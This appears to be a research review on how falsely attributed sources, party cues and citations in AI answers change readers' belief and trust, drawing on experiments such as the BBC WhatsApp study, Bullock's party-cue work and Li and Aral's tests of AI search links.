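The BBC is an unusually strong test case because 61% of the British public trusted it in 2023, more than trusted any other news organisation. Vaccari and colleagues did not ask participants whether they trusted the BBC, so the 0.21 SD effect is an average across those who trusted it and those who did not. If the name had no effect on the remaining 39%, its effect on those who trusted the BBC would have been about a third of an SD.

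They found little sign that education, ideology or interest in news altered the effect. But they tested only one broadcaster and two topics, and they showed the source as a large logo in a chat. AI answers more often name their source in a phrase or a small link, which readers may overlook.

Vaccari and colleagues summarise two earlier WhatsApp experiments with partly different results. Munger and colleagues (2024) found that people in Mexico and Colombia considered false news stories more credible when they included a link to the outlet that had really published them. Tsang (2021) varied the source of a story about Chinese police in Hong Kong and found no overall effect on whether people thought it was fake. The source made a difference only for supporters of the extradition bill who saw the story attributed to a pro-opposition outlet. Neither experiment compared true stories with false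 ones.

### Why real publishers' names can change so little

The main evidence against a large effect comes from Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*. They showed 562 Americans 24 real headlines, half true and half false, formatted as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, and a third also saw a banner with its logo. Participants who could see the publisher were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and no more or less willing to share them.

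A second experiment, with 1,845 people, also found no difference between the banner and the grey type. Every group saw a publisher's name, so the experiment tested the effect of making a source more prominent, not the effect of naming one.

Dias and colleagues suspected that a publisher's name added little to what people had already worked out from the headline. They asked one group how much they trusted each publisher and another how accurate they found the headlines with the publisher hidden. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was high for the original 24 headlines, at 0.73. For a broader set of 600 headlines from 60 mainstream, highly partisan and fake-news sites, it was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. Trusted outlets mostly publish headlines that look plausible on their own, so a reader who learns that such a headline came from a trusted newspaper has little reason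 to revise her judgement.

If this is right, a publisher's name should matter when its reputation doesn't match the headline's plausibility. In a final experiment with 2,007 people, Dias and colleagues showed some participants headlines with the publisher's web address and others the headlines alone. Naming a mainstream publisher raised belief mainly in headlines that people otherwise found implausible, while naming a distrusted one lowered belief mainly in plausible headlines.

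Showing the publisher of plausible headlines from distrusted sites would have cast doubt on more true headlines than false ones. Of 120 such headlines, 65 were entirely true, 34 contained some falsehood, and the researchers could not determine whether the other 21 were true.

Some of the mismatch pattern could be an artefact, because the researchers used the same group's ratings both to measure how plausible a headline was and to set the baseline for the effect of the name. If that group happened to rate a headline too low, the headline would look both less plausible and more helped by the name. However, the pattern would also appear if readers treated a name as evidence.

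Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the same reader, who thinks a statistics office is nine times as likely to publish a claim if it is true as if it is false, accepts that the office published it.

| Her confidence before seeing the name | Her confidence afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7 points |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

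The name adds little when she already thinks a claim is 90% likely, as she would for most real headlines from trusted outlets. It raises her belief most for claims she doubts but does not rule out. It also adds little to claims she finds absurd, and in practice it would add even less, because she would suspect that the office never published them. Names raise actual readers' belief far less than these figures suggest, but the ordering should hold if readers treat names as evidence at all.

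This explains how Vaccari and colleagues and Dias and colleagues can both be right. When an attribution is genuine, the institution's own editors or statisticians have chosen the words, so the claim usually fits the name. A false attribution can put a trusted name on a claim the institution would have rejected. The WhatsApp messages carried false attributions. Without a source, readers mildly doubted both the true and false versions, and the BBC's name made both more believable. The two versions were about equally plausible to begin with, which would explain why the name helped them about equally.

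The mismatch may not be the whole explanation. Dias and colleagues used many outlets, including some that participants distrusted or did not know, whereas Vaccari and colleagues used the BBC, Britain's most trusted news organisation. Participants in the BBC study also spent at least half a minute on a single message, instead of rating 24 headlines in succession. Both differences would make the BBC's name more influential.

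The account implies that the most obvious errors in AI answers are not the most persuasive. Models tend to produce claims that sound reasonable, and if a claim sounds reasonable to someone who knows the subject, they will believe it without a name attached. But on many questions, readers have no firm expectation. Most people have no idea whether poetry improves memory by 27%, so a researcher's name can affect whether they believe it.

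### Whole articles and online searches

AI answers usually give readers more than a headline, so it matters whether a source's name still affects belief when there is more to read. Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*. On ten days in early 2020, they selected popular articles published within the previous day, from both mainstream outlets and low-quality sites. They asked 7,274 Americans whether each article's central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Some participants saw only the headline and opening, and others saw the whole article. Within each group, some read plain text with no source, and others saw the material as it appeared on the publisher's site. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at the same time.

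When people could read the whole article, seeing that it came from a mainstream outlet raised the share who called it true by 4.3 percentage points (about 0.1 SD), from roughly 74%. Seeing that it came from a low-quality site lowered the share by 7 points, from roughly 54%. When people saw only the headline and opening, the mainstream outlet's name made no clear difference, but the low-quality site's name still lowered the share by about 6 points.

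The mismatch account predicts the small gain for mainstream outlets, since about three-quarters of readers believed those articles without knowing the source. It is harder to explain why naming the outlet raised belief only when the full text was shown. If readers used names as a shortcut, they should have relied on them more when they had less information. The result fits better with the finding that a reliable source adds more to a strong argument than to a weak one.

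A simpler possibility is that the 4.3 points include the effect of a professional-looking page. Participants who saw the source with the full text were looking at the outlet's own website, with its design and photographs. They were also three to four years older on average than those who saw the other versions. The researchers adjusted for age, but with a gap that large, the groups may have differed in other ways too.

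The full text helped readers more than the source did. It raised the share of articles they judged correctly by about 9 percentage points when they weren't shown the source, and by about 6 when they were.

In a second experiment, Aslett and colleagues encouraged half of 3,006 participants to search online before judging an article. This raised belief in true articles by 7.1 points, but also raised it for false or misleading ones by 5.9 points, from about 30%. The researchers suggest that searches soon after publication return other dubious sites that repeat the story, because fact-checkers have not yet addressed it. They did not test that explanation.

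The result matters for false attributions because searching for a claim is different from checking its source. A search may turn up other pages that repeat the claim and leave the reader more confident in it. Opening the page that the AI answer credits would show her whether the institution made the claim at all, but Aslett and colleagues tested only searching.

### What makes a name more or less persuasive

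A source's name influences readers most when they have no existing attitude to a topic and don't know much about it. In the meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, the advantage of a credible source over a non-credible one was 0.75 SD among people with no existing attitude and low or moderate knowledge, and 0.46 SD among those with no attitude but high knowledge. Among people who already held an attitude, it was 0.33 SD with low or moderate knowledge and 0.24 SD with high knowledge.

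Kumkale and colleagues inferred these conditions from the topics and descriptions in each study. For example, they assumed that people would have views on abortion or gun control but not on a fictitious product or a peace negotiation between two unfamiliar countries. Studies of obscure topics may differ from studies of familiar ones in other ways, and many of them were small. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a false attribution would change beliefs more in an answer about an obscure regulation than in one about a long-running political argument.

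It is less clear whether a personal stake in the issue weakens the effect. In the 1981 examination study, the source influenced only students whom the change would not affect. In the studies that Kumkale and colleagues pooled, the credible source's advantage among people with existing attitudes was 0.33 SD when the issue affected them and 0.31 SD when it did not. A personal stake therefore gives a reader little protection against a false attribution, at least if she already has an opinion. Only two of the pooled comparisons involved high stakes and no prior attitude, which is too few to show whether a stake protects readers who have not yet formed an opinion.

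The reader also has to trust the name, and on political subjects that trust can depend on which side the source seems to be on. Traberg, Harjani and colleagues tested this in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (2024), as part of five experiments with 20,477 participants. Sources that shared a participant's politics made misinformation more convincing, but only if they were also highly credible. Sources from the other side had no effect. An earlier paper by Traberg and van der Linden, *Birds of a feather are persuaded together* (2022), likewise attributes the influence of political similarity to perceived credibility. People seem to find sources on their own side persuasive largely because they consider them credible.

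A false attribution to a partisan newspaper would therefore persuade mainly readers on the paper's own side, whereas one to a broadcaster or statistics office that most people trust could persuade readers on both sides. Cues from political parties raise separate questions, because readers learn from them what their side wants as well as what is true.

The best guess is that naming an institution most readers trust adds about 0.2 SD to belief immediately after reading, for a claim they neither firmly accept nor reject. A reasonable range is 0.1 to 0.4 SD. The 0.2 figure comes from the false messages in the BBC experiment. The low end is close to what Aslett and colleagues found for mainstream articles that most readers believed anyway. The high end matches the average for source cues on social media. It is also about what would remain of the 0.75 SD advantage on unfamiliar topics if half of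 that advantage came from distrust of the weaker source.

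## How far do party cues move opinions on policy?

When people learn that their own party supports a policy, they usually become somewhat more favourable to it, while support from the other party can make them less favourable. The best-known early experiment found very large effects, but its participants were committed partisans who read little about the policy. When a text also explains the policy, as most AI answers do, a party's name probably moves each side by about four points on a 100-point scale. The two sides tend to move in opposite directions, so a false attribution to a party can divide opinion without changing the average.

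### The standard experiment

A party cue is information about whether a political party or its leaders support or oppose something. To measure its effect, researchers usually describe a policy to everyone and tell a randomly chosen group where a party stands. They then compare support with and without the cue, separately among the party's followers and its opponents. *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (Ferrari, 2026) summarises a study in which Barber and Pope told some voters that Donald Trump supported a higher minimum wage and others that he opposed it. Republicans tended to move towards the position they were told he held.

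These experiments measure attitudes, whereas the BBC experiment measured belief in a factual claim.

In Geoffrey Cohen's classic study, *Party over Policy* (2003), students apparently cared more about which party backed a welfare policy than about what it offered. Cohen gave them a news article about the policy, which was generous in some versions and stringent in others, and varied which party supported it. Bullock (2011), in the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate*, converts the results of this and other experiments to percentages of the response scale, so one step on a five-category scale counts as 25%. In those units, reversing the parties' positions moved students' opinions by 25% to 43%, while changing the policy from generous to stringent moved them by only 15% to 21%.

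Bullock's own experiments tested ordinary adults and gave them more to read about the policy. In the first, participants read a 16-paragraph news article about a fictional governor's bill on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The bill expanded Medicaid in some versions of the article and cut it in others. Some versions gave no party labels, while others reported that most Democratic legislators had voted for the bill and most Republicans against it, or the reverse. The votes were invented, so this experiment, like the one at Yale in 1951, also tested false attributions.

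This time the policy mattered more than the party cues. Reversing the policy moved attitudes by 21% to 28% of the scale, while reversing the party cues moved them by 9% to 11%. Two other studies in Bullock's list are useful for comparison. Berinsky (2009) asked Americans about military intervention in South Korea, and Slothuus and de Vreese (2010) asked Danes about a trade agreement and about privatising home care for older people.

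| Study | Participants | Effect of changing the party cues | Effect of changing the policy content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28 to 79 strongly partisan students per study | 25–43% | 15–21% |
| Slothuus and de Vreese | 925 Danish adults | 13% (home care), 20% (trade) | Not measurable |
| Berinsky | 4,019 American adults | 12–22% | 5–12% |
| Bullock | 2,473 and 3,713 American adults | 9–11% | 21–28% |

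Several things could explain why Cohen's figures are so high. His students described themselves as extremely Democratic and liberal, or as extremely Republican and very conservative, and such people have the most reason to follow a party. They read only one or two paragraphs about the policy, compared with ten in Bullock's articles. And in samples of a few dozen, only a large difference can be distinguished from chance, so published results tend to be too high. We can't tell from the table how much each of these contributed.

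The comparison between party and policy also depends on how much the two policies differ. Bullock's bill either gave Medicaid to nearly 100,000 people or took it away from them. A smaller difference between the two versions would presumably have changed readers' opinions less, and the party cues might have looked more powerful by comparison. So the last column is weak evidence about whether voters generally care more about policy than party.

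The figures for party cues don't measure the effect of one false attribution either. They mostly compare people told that their party supports a policy with people told that it opposes the policy, much as the older credibility experiments compared a trusted name with a distrusted one. If each cue moves opinion equally far from where it would be with no cue, the effect of one cue is half of Bullock's 9% to 11%, or about five points on a 100-point scale. Those five points still combine the effects of learning both parties' positions at once.

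### Cues in real news and alongside policy detail

Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, compared news articles containing party cues with the same articles without them. He sampled 70 articles about political proposals from a large pool of real news and tested both versions of each on representative samples of Americans, 12,177 people in total. The cues had "mostly modest effects on policy opinions". Skytte had suspected that earlier findings might not carry over to real news, which often explains the policy more fully and signals the parties' positions more subtly and ambiguously than texts written for experiments.

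This is probably the best available guide to an AI answer that summarises political news, because it doesn't depend on one topic or on an invented article. But it may understate the effect of a false attribution, which can surprise readers. Many people already know where the parties stand on prominent issues and learn nothing new from an article that repeats those positions. If an AI answer wrongly reported that Republican leaders supported a carbon tax, a Republican reader would either disbelieve it or have a new reason to reconsider her view of the tax. She would have no reason to disbelieve a similar claim about an obscure measure, such as a change to the licensing of hearing aids.

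AI answers can also state party cues more plainly than journalists do. A news article may reveal a party's position by quoting a senator in its ninth paragraph, while a four-sentence summary may open by stating that Republicans oppose the bill. When a user asks which party supports a bill, the answer consists entirely of the party cue. Skytte's result applies less well to such cases.

One theory of party cues is that people use their party's position as a shortcut, assuming that the party has examined the policy and shares their aims. If so, policy detail should weaken the cue, because people would rely on the party less when they know more about the policy, think harder about it, or both. The other main theory is that people defend their party out of loyalty and interpret whatever they read accordingly, in which case extra detail might not weaken the cue.

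Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments on American adults. They gave some participants factual details about a policy and put others in conditions that demanded more mental effort. The details weakened the influence of party cues, but mental effort alone did not. The strength of the effect varied by issue, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026).

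This finding fits half of the shortcut theory. It also makes sense if readers treat a party's position as evidence, because someone who knows only who supports a bill has nothing else to judge it by, however hard she thinks. But the finding doesn't rule out loyalty. The NOMIS Foundation notes that some people may use the details to judge the policy, while others may search the details for signs of what people like themselves are supposed to think.

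How far people follow party cues depends on the kind of policy detail they have, as well as the amount. An LSE blog post (2019) describes an experiment in which Democrats were willing to support either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one their party backed. They stopped following their party once the researchers explained that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people. Party cues also had less influence on a policy with an obvious ideological direction than on an ambiguous one.

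An AI answer that credits the wrong party with a tax plan may therefore do less damage if it also explains who would pay. A long account of the bill's passage through committee would help less, because it would not help readers judge whether the plan is a good one. Details also offer no protection if they are wrong, which is quite possible in an answer that already contains one error.

Party cues have some effect even when people are given full detail about a policy, as Bullock found with ten paragraphs of it. Ferrari cites work by Slothuus and Bisgaard in which the cues also influenced people who had a clear material interest in the policy.

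Ferrari instead warned people about the cues. Participants read that party cues lead partisans to adopt their party's positions, and that relying on them can lead people to support policies they would reject on reflection. When the cue was that Republicans in Congress supported the policies, the warning reduced its influence by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and by 6 points among Democrats, although the second figure was only marginally significant. When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning made no significant difference. The warning also made partisans less confident that they could infer a policy's content from a party's position. This doubt, rather than harder thinking, may explain why the warning worked where it did.

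The best guess is that an AI answer that explains a policy and adds one false party cue shifts opinion by about four points on a 100-point scale among people who identify with a party, measured immediately after reading. This is slightly less than half of Bullock's figure because the answer may name only one party and Skytte found mostly modest effects. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the shift is 0.16 SD. A reasonable range is 1 to 10 points. The low end applies to issues on which readers already know the parties' positions. The high end applies to unfamiliar policies that the answer barely explains, and is about half of the larger effects found by Berinsky and by Slothuus and de Vreese.

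### Backlash against the other party

A party's endorsement can also push its opponents away from a position. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that this helped make Republicans more sceptical about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and used software to track how often news coverage carried cues from party leaders and other possible influences. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans.

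On this account, Democrats who endorsed climate science made Republicans doubt it more. Big Think reports that the cues changed before opinion did, and that changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the cues. That order is consistent with the account, but timing alone can't rule out a third cause, such as a campaign by industry groups that intensified whenever Democrats took up the issue.

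Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the idea that cues from politicians can make some people more sceptical. This is stronger evidence of cause, but it covers only one issue, which the parties had argued about for decades. Republicans may react less strongly to Democratic support for something they have never heard of.

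Climate change is also unusual because it is a question of fact as well as policy. Traberg and colleagues found that sources from the other side had no effect on belief in misinformation. If their result is typical, backlash is weaker for factual claims than for policies, and climate change may be an exception because each side came to treat the facts as part of its opponents' programme.

Support from the other party may sometimes make a policy more appealing. *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024), a working paper, tests how a party's supporters react when the other party unexpectedly backs their own party's proposal. The survey experiments suggest that they take this as a sign of a good policy rather than a sign that their leaders have compromised. Unlike the people in the climate study, they already had their own party's endorsement. A false claim that both parties support a bill might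 therefore persuade more people than a false claim that one does, because neither side would have a partisan reason to object.

### How opposite effects cancel

Suppose an AI answer about road charges falsely states that one party's leaders support them. Half the public identifies with that party and the other half with its rival. Support rises by four points in the first group and falls by four in the second.

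| Average support for road charges, 0–100 | Without the false attribution | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named party's supporters (half the public) | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| The rival party's supporters (half the public) | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups | 20 | 28 | +8 |

The overall change is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0. A pollster who tracked only the national average would conclude that the answer had no effect, even though everyone in the example moved and the gap between the parties grew by two-fifths. Researchers who report only an average for all participants can make the same mistake.

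The effects cancel exactly only because the two groups are equal in size and react equally strongly. If the named party's opponents moved by six points instead of four, the false endorsement would lower average support by one point. If they did not react at all, it would raise average support by two points. Someone trying to defeat road charges through false attribution might do best to credit them to whichever party provokes the stronger backlash.

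Americans on the left and right seem to react about equally to party cues. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports four experiments, each with more than 1,200 participants. Two used samples matched to the population on certain characteristics and found that liberals and conservatives were similarly receptive. The third used a convenience sample and found that conservatives followed party cues more. The fourth used a representative sample and again found similar responses on most measures of ideology, with right-wing authoritarianism as the exception. When two parties have similar numbers of followers, the opposing reactions of each side could therefore realistically almost cancel out. This would be less likely in a country with six parties, where most people may have no strong feelings about the party named in an answer.

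Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed the experiments in the book *The Power of Partisanship*. He agreed that a party's support for a policy raises support among its followers and lowers it among its opponents, but argued that this doesn't show that partisanship causes the shifts. The researchers had randomised the cue but not how strongly people felt about their party. Republicans and Democrats also differ in age, religion and the news they follow, and any of these could affect how they respond. The experiments therefore don't establish that false attributions will do more damage as people become more partisan.

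His objection does not weaken the four-point estimate, because adding a false attribution to an answer changes the cue, not readers' partisanship. But the objection does mean the estimate can't be scaled for a more or less polarised country without further evidence.

### Neutral institutions as party cues

Statistics offices and health agencies don't belong to parties, but their names can work like party cues if trust in them divides along party lines, as it often does in the United States. In June 2026, Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* found Republicans more confident than Democrats in the military by 46 points, the police by 45 and the Supreme Court by 40. Democrats had more confidence in universities, public schools, newspapers and television news.

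Trust in federal agencies has shifted quickly since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) asked about health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. The health research organisation KFF (2026) asked about the CDC's vaccine information. The pollster YouGov asked about the government's economic data, and AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked about information from federal agencies in general.

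| Share who trust it | Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC health recommendations | Harvard, March–April 2026 | 67% (63% in 2025) | 34% (92% in 2025) |
| CDC information on vaccines | KFF, January 2026 | 43% | 55% (88% in September 2023) |
| Federal economic data | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 67% | 22% (54% in March 2025) |
| Information from federal agencies | AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 49% (26% in 2024) | 41% (72% in 2024) |

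The first two rows point in opposite directions, although both concern the CDC. The difference in topic may explain this, since a Republican can trust the agency on diet and distrust it on vaccines. According to Fortune (2026), vaccination was the only issue in the AP-NORC survey without a substantial party divide, with about six in ten people in each party having little or no trust in the government on it. But topic may not explain all of the difference. In February, YouGov found that more Republicans (36%) than Democrats (26%) considered the CDC untrustworthy in general, which fits poorly with the Harvard poll a few weeks later.

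Wording matters for statistics too. YouGov found a 45-point partisan gap on economic data, but SSRS (2026), another polling firm, found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in whether they tend to trust federal statistics. YouGov's question mentioned data "reported about the economy by the federal government", which may have made people think of the administration. If so, an AI answer that credits a figure to "the federal government" might divide readers more than one that names a statistical agency, though nobody seems to have tested this.

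Americans' trust in news organisations also divides along party lines. YouGov (2026) measured net trust in 48 outlets, defined as the share of people who find an outlet trustworthy minus the share who find it untrustworthy. Democrats' net trust exceeded Republicans' by 85 points for CNN, 78 for the public broadcaster PBS and 73 for the *New York Times*. Republicans' net trust in Fox News was 85 points higher than Democrats'. Because net trust also counts distrust, its gaps tend to be about twice as large as gaps in the share who trust an outlet, so an 85-point gap is roughly comparable to the 45-point gap on economic data. Only ten outlets had positive net trust in both parties, among them the Weather Channel, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, so a false attribution to one of those ten could persuade readers on both sides.

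But readers can distrust a source without moving away from the claims attributed to it. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a factual claim. If she thinks an agency is as likely to publish such a claim when it is false as when it is true, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the agency's name leaves her confidence at 50%. Her confidence falls only if she thinks the agency is more likely to publish such a claim when it is false than when it is true. If she thinks it is twice as likely, her confidence drops to 33%. Most people who distrust the CDC probably think it is careless or politically constrained, which would make its name uninformative to them.

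If attributing a claim to an institution raises belief by five points among the half of the public that trusts the institution, and has no effect on the rest, average belief still rises by 2.5 points. When a factual claim is attributed to an institution that divides the parties, it is therefore more reasonable to expect a reduced average effect than no effect. The parties are more likely to move in opposite directions when the institution recommends a policy that people associate with one of them.

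Party cues may have affected opinions of the new federal dietary guidelines. The Harvard poll found that 94% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats supported the advice to limit sugar and highly processed food, but 83% of Republicans and only 37% of Democrats supported the changes to the guidelines as a whole. Some Democrats may have been reacting to the administration that made the changes. Others may have disliked the advice to consume more beef and whole milk, which 44% of Democrats supported, and a poll cannot separate the two reasons.

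Gallup says confidence in institutions now varies with who holds power, so the party more likely to trust the source named in a false attribution can change within a year or two. In spring 2025, an invented CDC recommendation would have named an agency that 92% of Democrats trusted. A year later, Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to trust the agency. If an AI answer credits the CDC without giving a date, readers also have to guess which administration the CDC was under.

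## Do citations in AI answers raise trust even when they are wrong?

Adding links to an AI answer makes people trust it a little more, and wrong links seem to raise trust nearly as much as correct ones, mainly because few readers look at them. In the largest experiment, the gain was only 1.5% of the rating scale. However, most researchers have measured trust in the whole answer rather than belief in a particular claim.

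The two main experiments took place in March and early April 2024, when AI answers without links were still common. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that six more recent chatbots, when told to cite their sources, gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers. Readers who now expect links may be less impressed by them, or more suspicious of answers without them, so the 2024 figures are only a rough guide to the present.

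### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. A random 785 saw the answers with clickable links, another 814 saw the same text without links, and the rest saw other designs. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into a trust score.

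Links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.020), or 1.5% of the six-point range from bottom to top. They also raised willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. The regression statistics in the supplement imply that individual ratings had an SD of about 1.25 points, so the gain in trust was about 0.07 SD, a third of what the BBC's name added to belief in false WhatsApp messages.

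The standard error makes the result look more certain than it is, because it is calculated as if one person's nine ratings came from nine people. Li and Aral also ran a better check, using a computer to reshuffle participants between the groups 500 times and counting how often chance produced so large a gap. This gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing. The p-value for trust would correspond to a standard error of about 0.04. The links probably raised trust, but the increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.17 points.

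To test the effect of wrong links, the researchers made versions of seven of the nine answers with one link altered. Each person in the link group saw three of these altered versions, chosen at random, and the other four answers intact. The altered link was broken in five of the answers and led to a working but irrelevant page in the other two.

| Change to the links | Effect on trust, 1–7 scale | Approximate 95% interval |
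|---|---|---|
| Adding links to an answer without any | +0.091 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Altering one link (seven answers) | −0.021 | −0.05 to 0.01 |
| Breaking one link (five answers) | −0.021 | −0.05 to 0.01 |
| Sending one link to an irrelevant page (two answers) | −0.009 | −0.14 to 0.12 |

Altering a link therefore removed little or none of the trust that links had added to an answer. The last row, on irrelevant pages, matters most for false attributions but has the weakest evidence. It matters most because an irrelevant page is like a missing claim, an error that remains common, while a broken link is like an invented document, which AI assistants now produce less often. Only two answers had irrelevant links, so the interval does not rule out that such a link removes the whole gain in trust.

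Also, only one link per answer was wrong, so participants who clicked a different link would not have found the error. People who click might trust an answer less if its only link is wrong, but few participants clicked. Those shown links averaged about a third of a click more per page than those without links, and spent six seconds longer on each page. Altering a link had no detectable effect on clicks or time. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a wrong link did not significantly lower their trust in that answer either.

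The researchers did not change the other two answers because Google had already got them wrong. The one on vaccines stated that a tetanus booster every ten years is recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the page it cited gave a much wider age range. Everyone in the link group saw this false attribution. Links made no detectable difference to trust in that answer, but with about 800 people in each group rating it once, an effect of 0.09 points would have been easy to miss.

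### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) made every citation wrong for some participants. On 13 March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive replies with no citation, one or five, and made the citations either valid or random. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

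Even the valid citations were added after the answers were written. The software searched Google for the text of each finished answer and attached the top results, much as some assistants match pages to sentences they have already written. For random citations, it used links it had found for other people's questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did.

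Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that the increase held "even when the citations were random", but they also report in the main text that random citations lowered trust. These findings can both be true because the first compares random citations with no citations, while the second compares them with non-random ones. In the supplement's regression table, having any citation adds 0.394 points, and having a random one subtracts 0.268. A random citation therefore adds a net 0.126 points compared with no citation, or 1.4% of the scale's range. The researchers give no significance test for this net figure. Judging by the spread of ratings and the size of the groups, its standard error is at least 0.1, so the table by itself doesn't establish that random citations raise trust.

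There are two reasons to think 0.126 is too low. First, if the two coefficients mean what they appear to mean, cited answers of both kinds should have scored about 0.28 points above uncited ones, but the gap between the plain averages was 0.41. The regression's adjustments for age, education and similar traits are unlikely to explain all of that difference.

The second is that most participants couldn't tell the two kinds of citation apart, because they looked the same unless someone moved the mouse over the numeral. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. To pull the overall average down by 0.268, random citations would have had to lower the rating by about 2.7 points each time someone checked. Yet checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Most of the 0.268 is therefore probably a chance difference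 between two groups of about a hundred people.

If so, random citations raised trust nearly as much as valid ones, and their true effect is between 0.1 and 0.4 points, or roughly 0.05 to 0.17 SD. They would be unlikely to do much worse, because a wrong citation can only reduce trust among readers who have some way of noticing that it is wrong.

### Why checkers trust answers less

People who checked a citation gave the answer lower ratings, which Ding and colleagues describe in their abstract as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations". Participants decided for themselves whether to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source, so this result does not show that checking reduces trust. The researchers give the same explanation in the body of the paper, where they treat checking as a sign of doubt.

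They also compared each checker's ratings for the three questions before a check with those for the three after it. Ratings did not drop significantly, even when the citation was random, which supports their explanation. If seeing an absurd web address sharply reduced trust, ratings for the next few answers should have fallen at least somewhat. To measure the effect of checking, a researcher would have to tell a random half of participants to check.

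"Checking" here also meant only seeing a source's address. To find out whether a page supports a claim, readers have to open it, which they do even less often. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 Americans used a chatbot with live web search to write a short essay on a controversial topic. They were told to look for credible and accurate information, and most had at least four rounds of conversation with the chatbot. On average, they clicked on a source less than once in the whole session, in all four of the layouts used to display sources. In the two most visible layouts, people passed the mouse over source cards about 25 times, so they were aware of the sources but did not feel the need to open them.

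Interviews and observation suggest the same. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to participants, even though they felt no need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sites Copilot had used. This would at least reveal when a cited page didn't contain the claim, provided they reached that page and read it.

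People do respond to source text when an interface shows it to them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one of which was better supported or more complete, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed each pair again with an explanation, such as the passages behind the better answer and a notice that the other had "no traceable origin". Workers picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

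That is a large change, but only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants also answered the second question straight after reading a notice that practically told them which answer to prefer. All the explanations were truthful. One worker remarked that an answer's "quoted sources look authoritative", but quotations made up by a model would look just as authoritative. The experiment therefore shows that source passages can steer people towards a better answer, but not how far false passages would steer them towards a worse one. Workers also tended to dismiss sources on matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film.

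### From trusting an answer to believing a claim

None of these experiments put an institution's name on a claim it had never made and then asked readers whether they believed the claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In June 2025, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Half the answers were wrong, sometimes dangerously. One gave a starting dose of labetalol that was five times too high. The screenshots showed source icons under the answer, a sign of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, which is closer to measuring belief than a general trust score is.

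Participants rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones (3.78 versus 3.63, a gap of 0.16 SD). Answers with source icons averaged 3.79, but after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no version of the screenshot differed significantly in rated accuracy from any other, including the plain one. Source icons alone therefore had very little effect. They were a very weak source cue, since they had no link to click and the text named no source.

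One version, which combined the icons with a phrase about how widely sources agreed, did contain something like a false attribution. Some people read that "plant experts agree" on how to look after a snake plant, and half of them then read the experiment's wrong answer, which was to water it every day and keep it in direct sun. Others read the same advice with a note that few sources gave these instructions.

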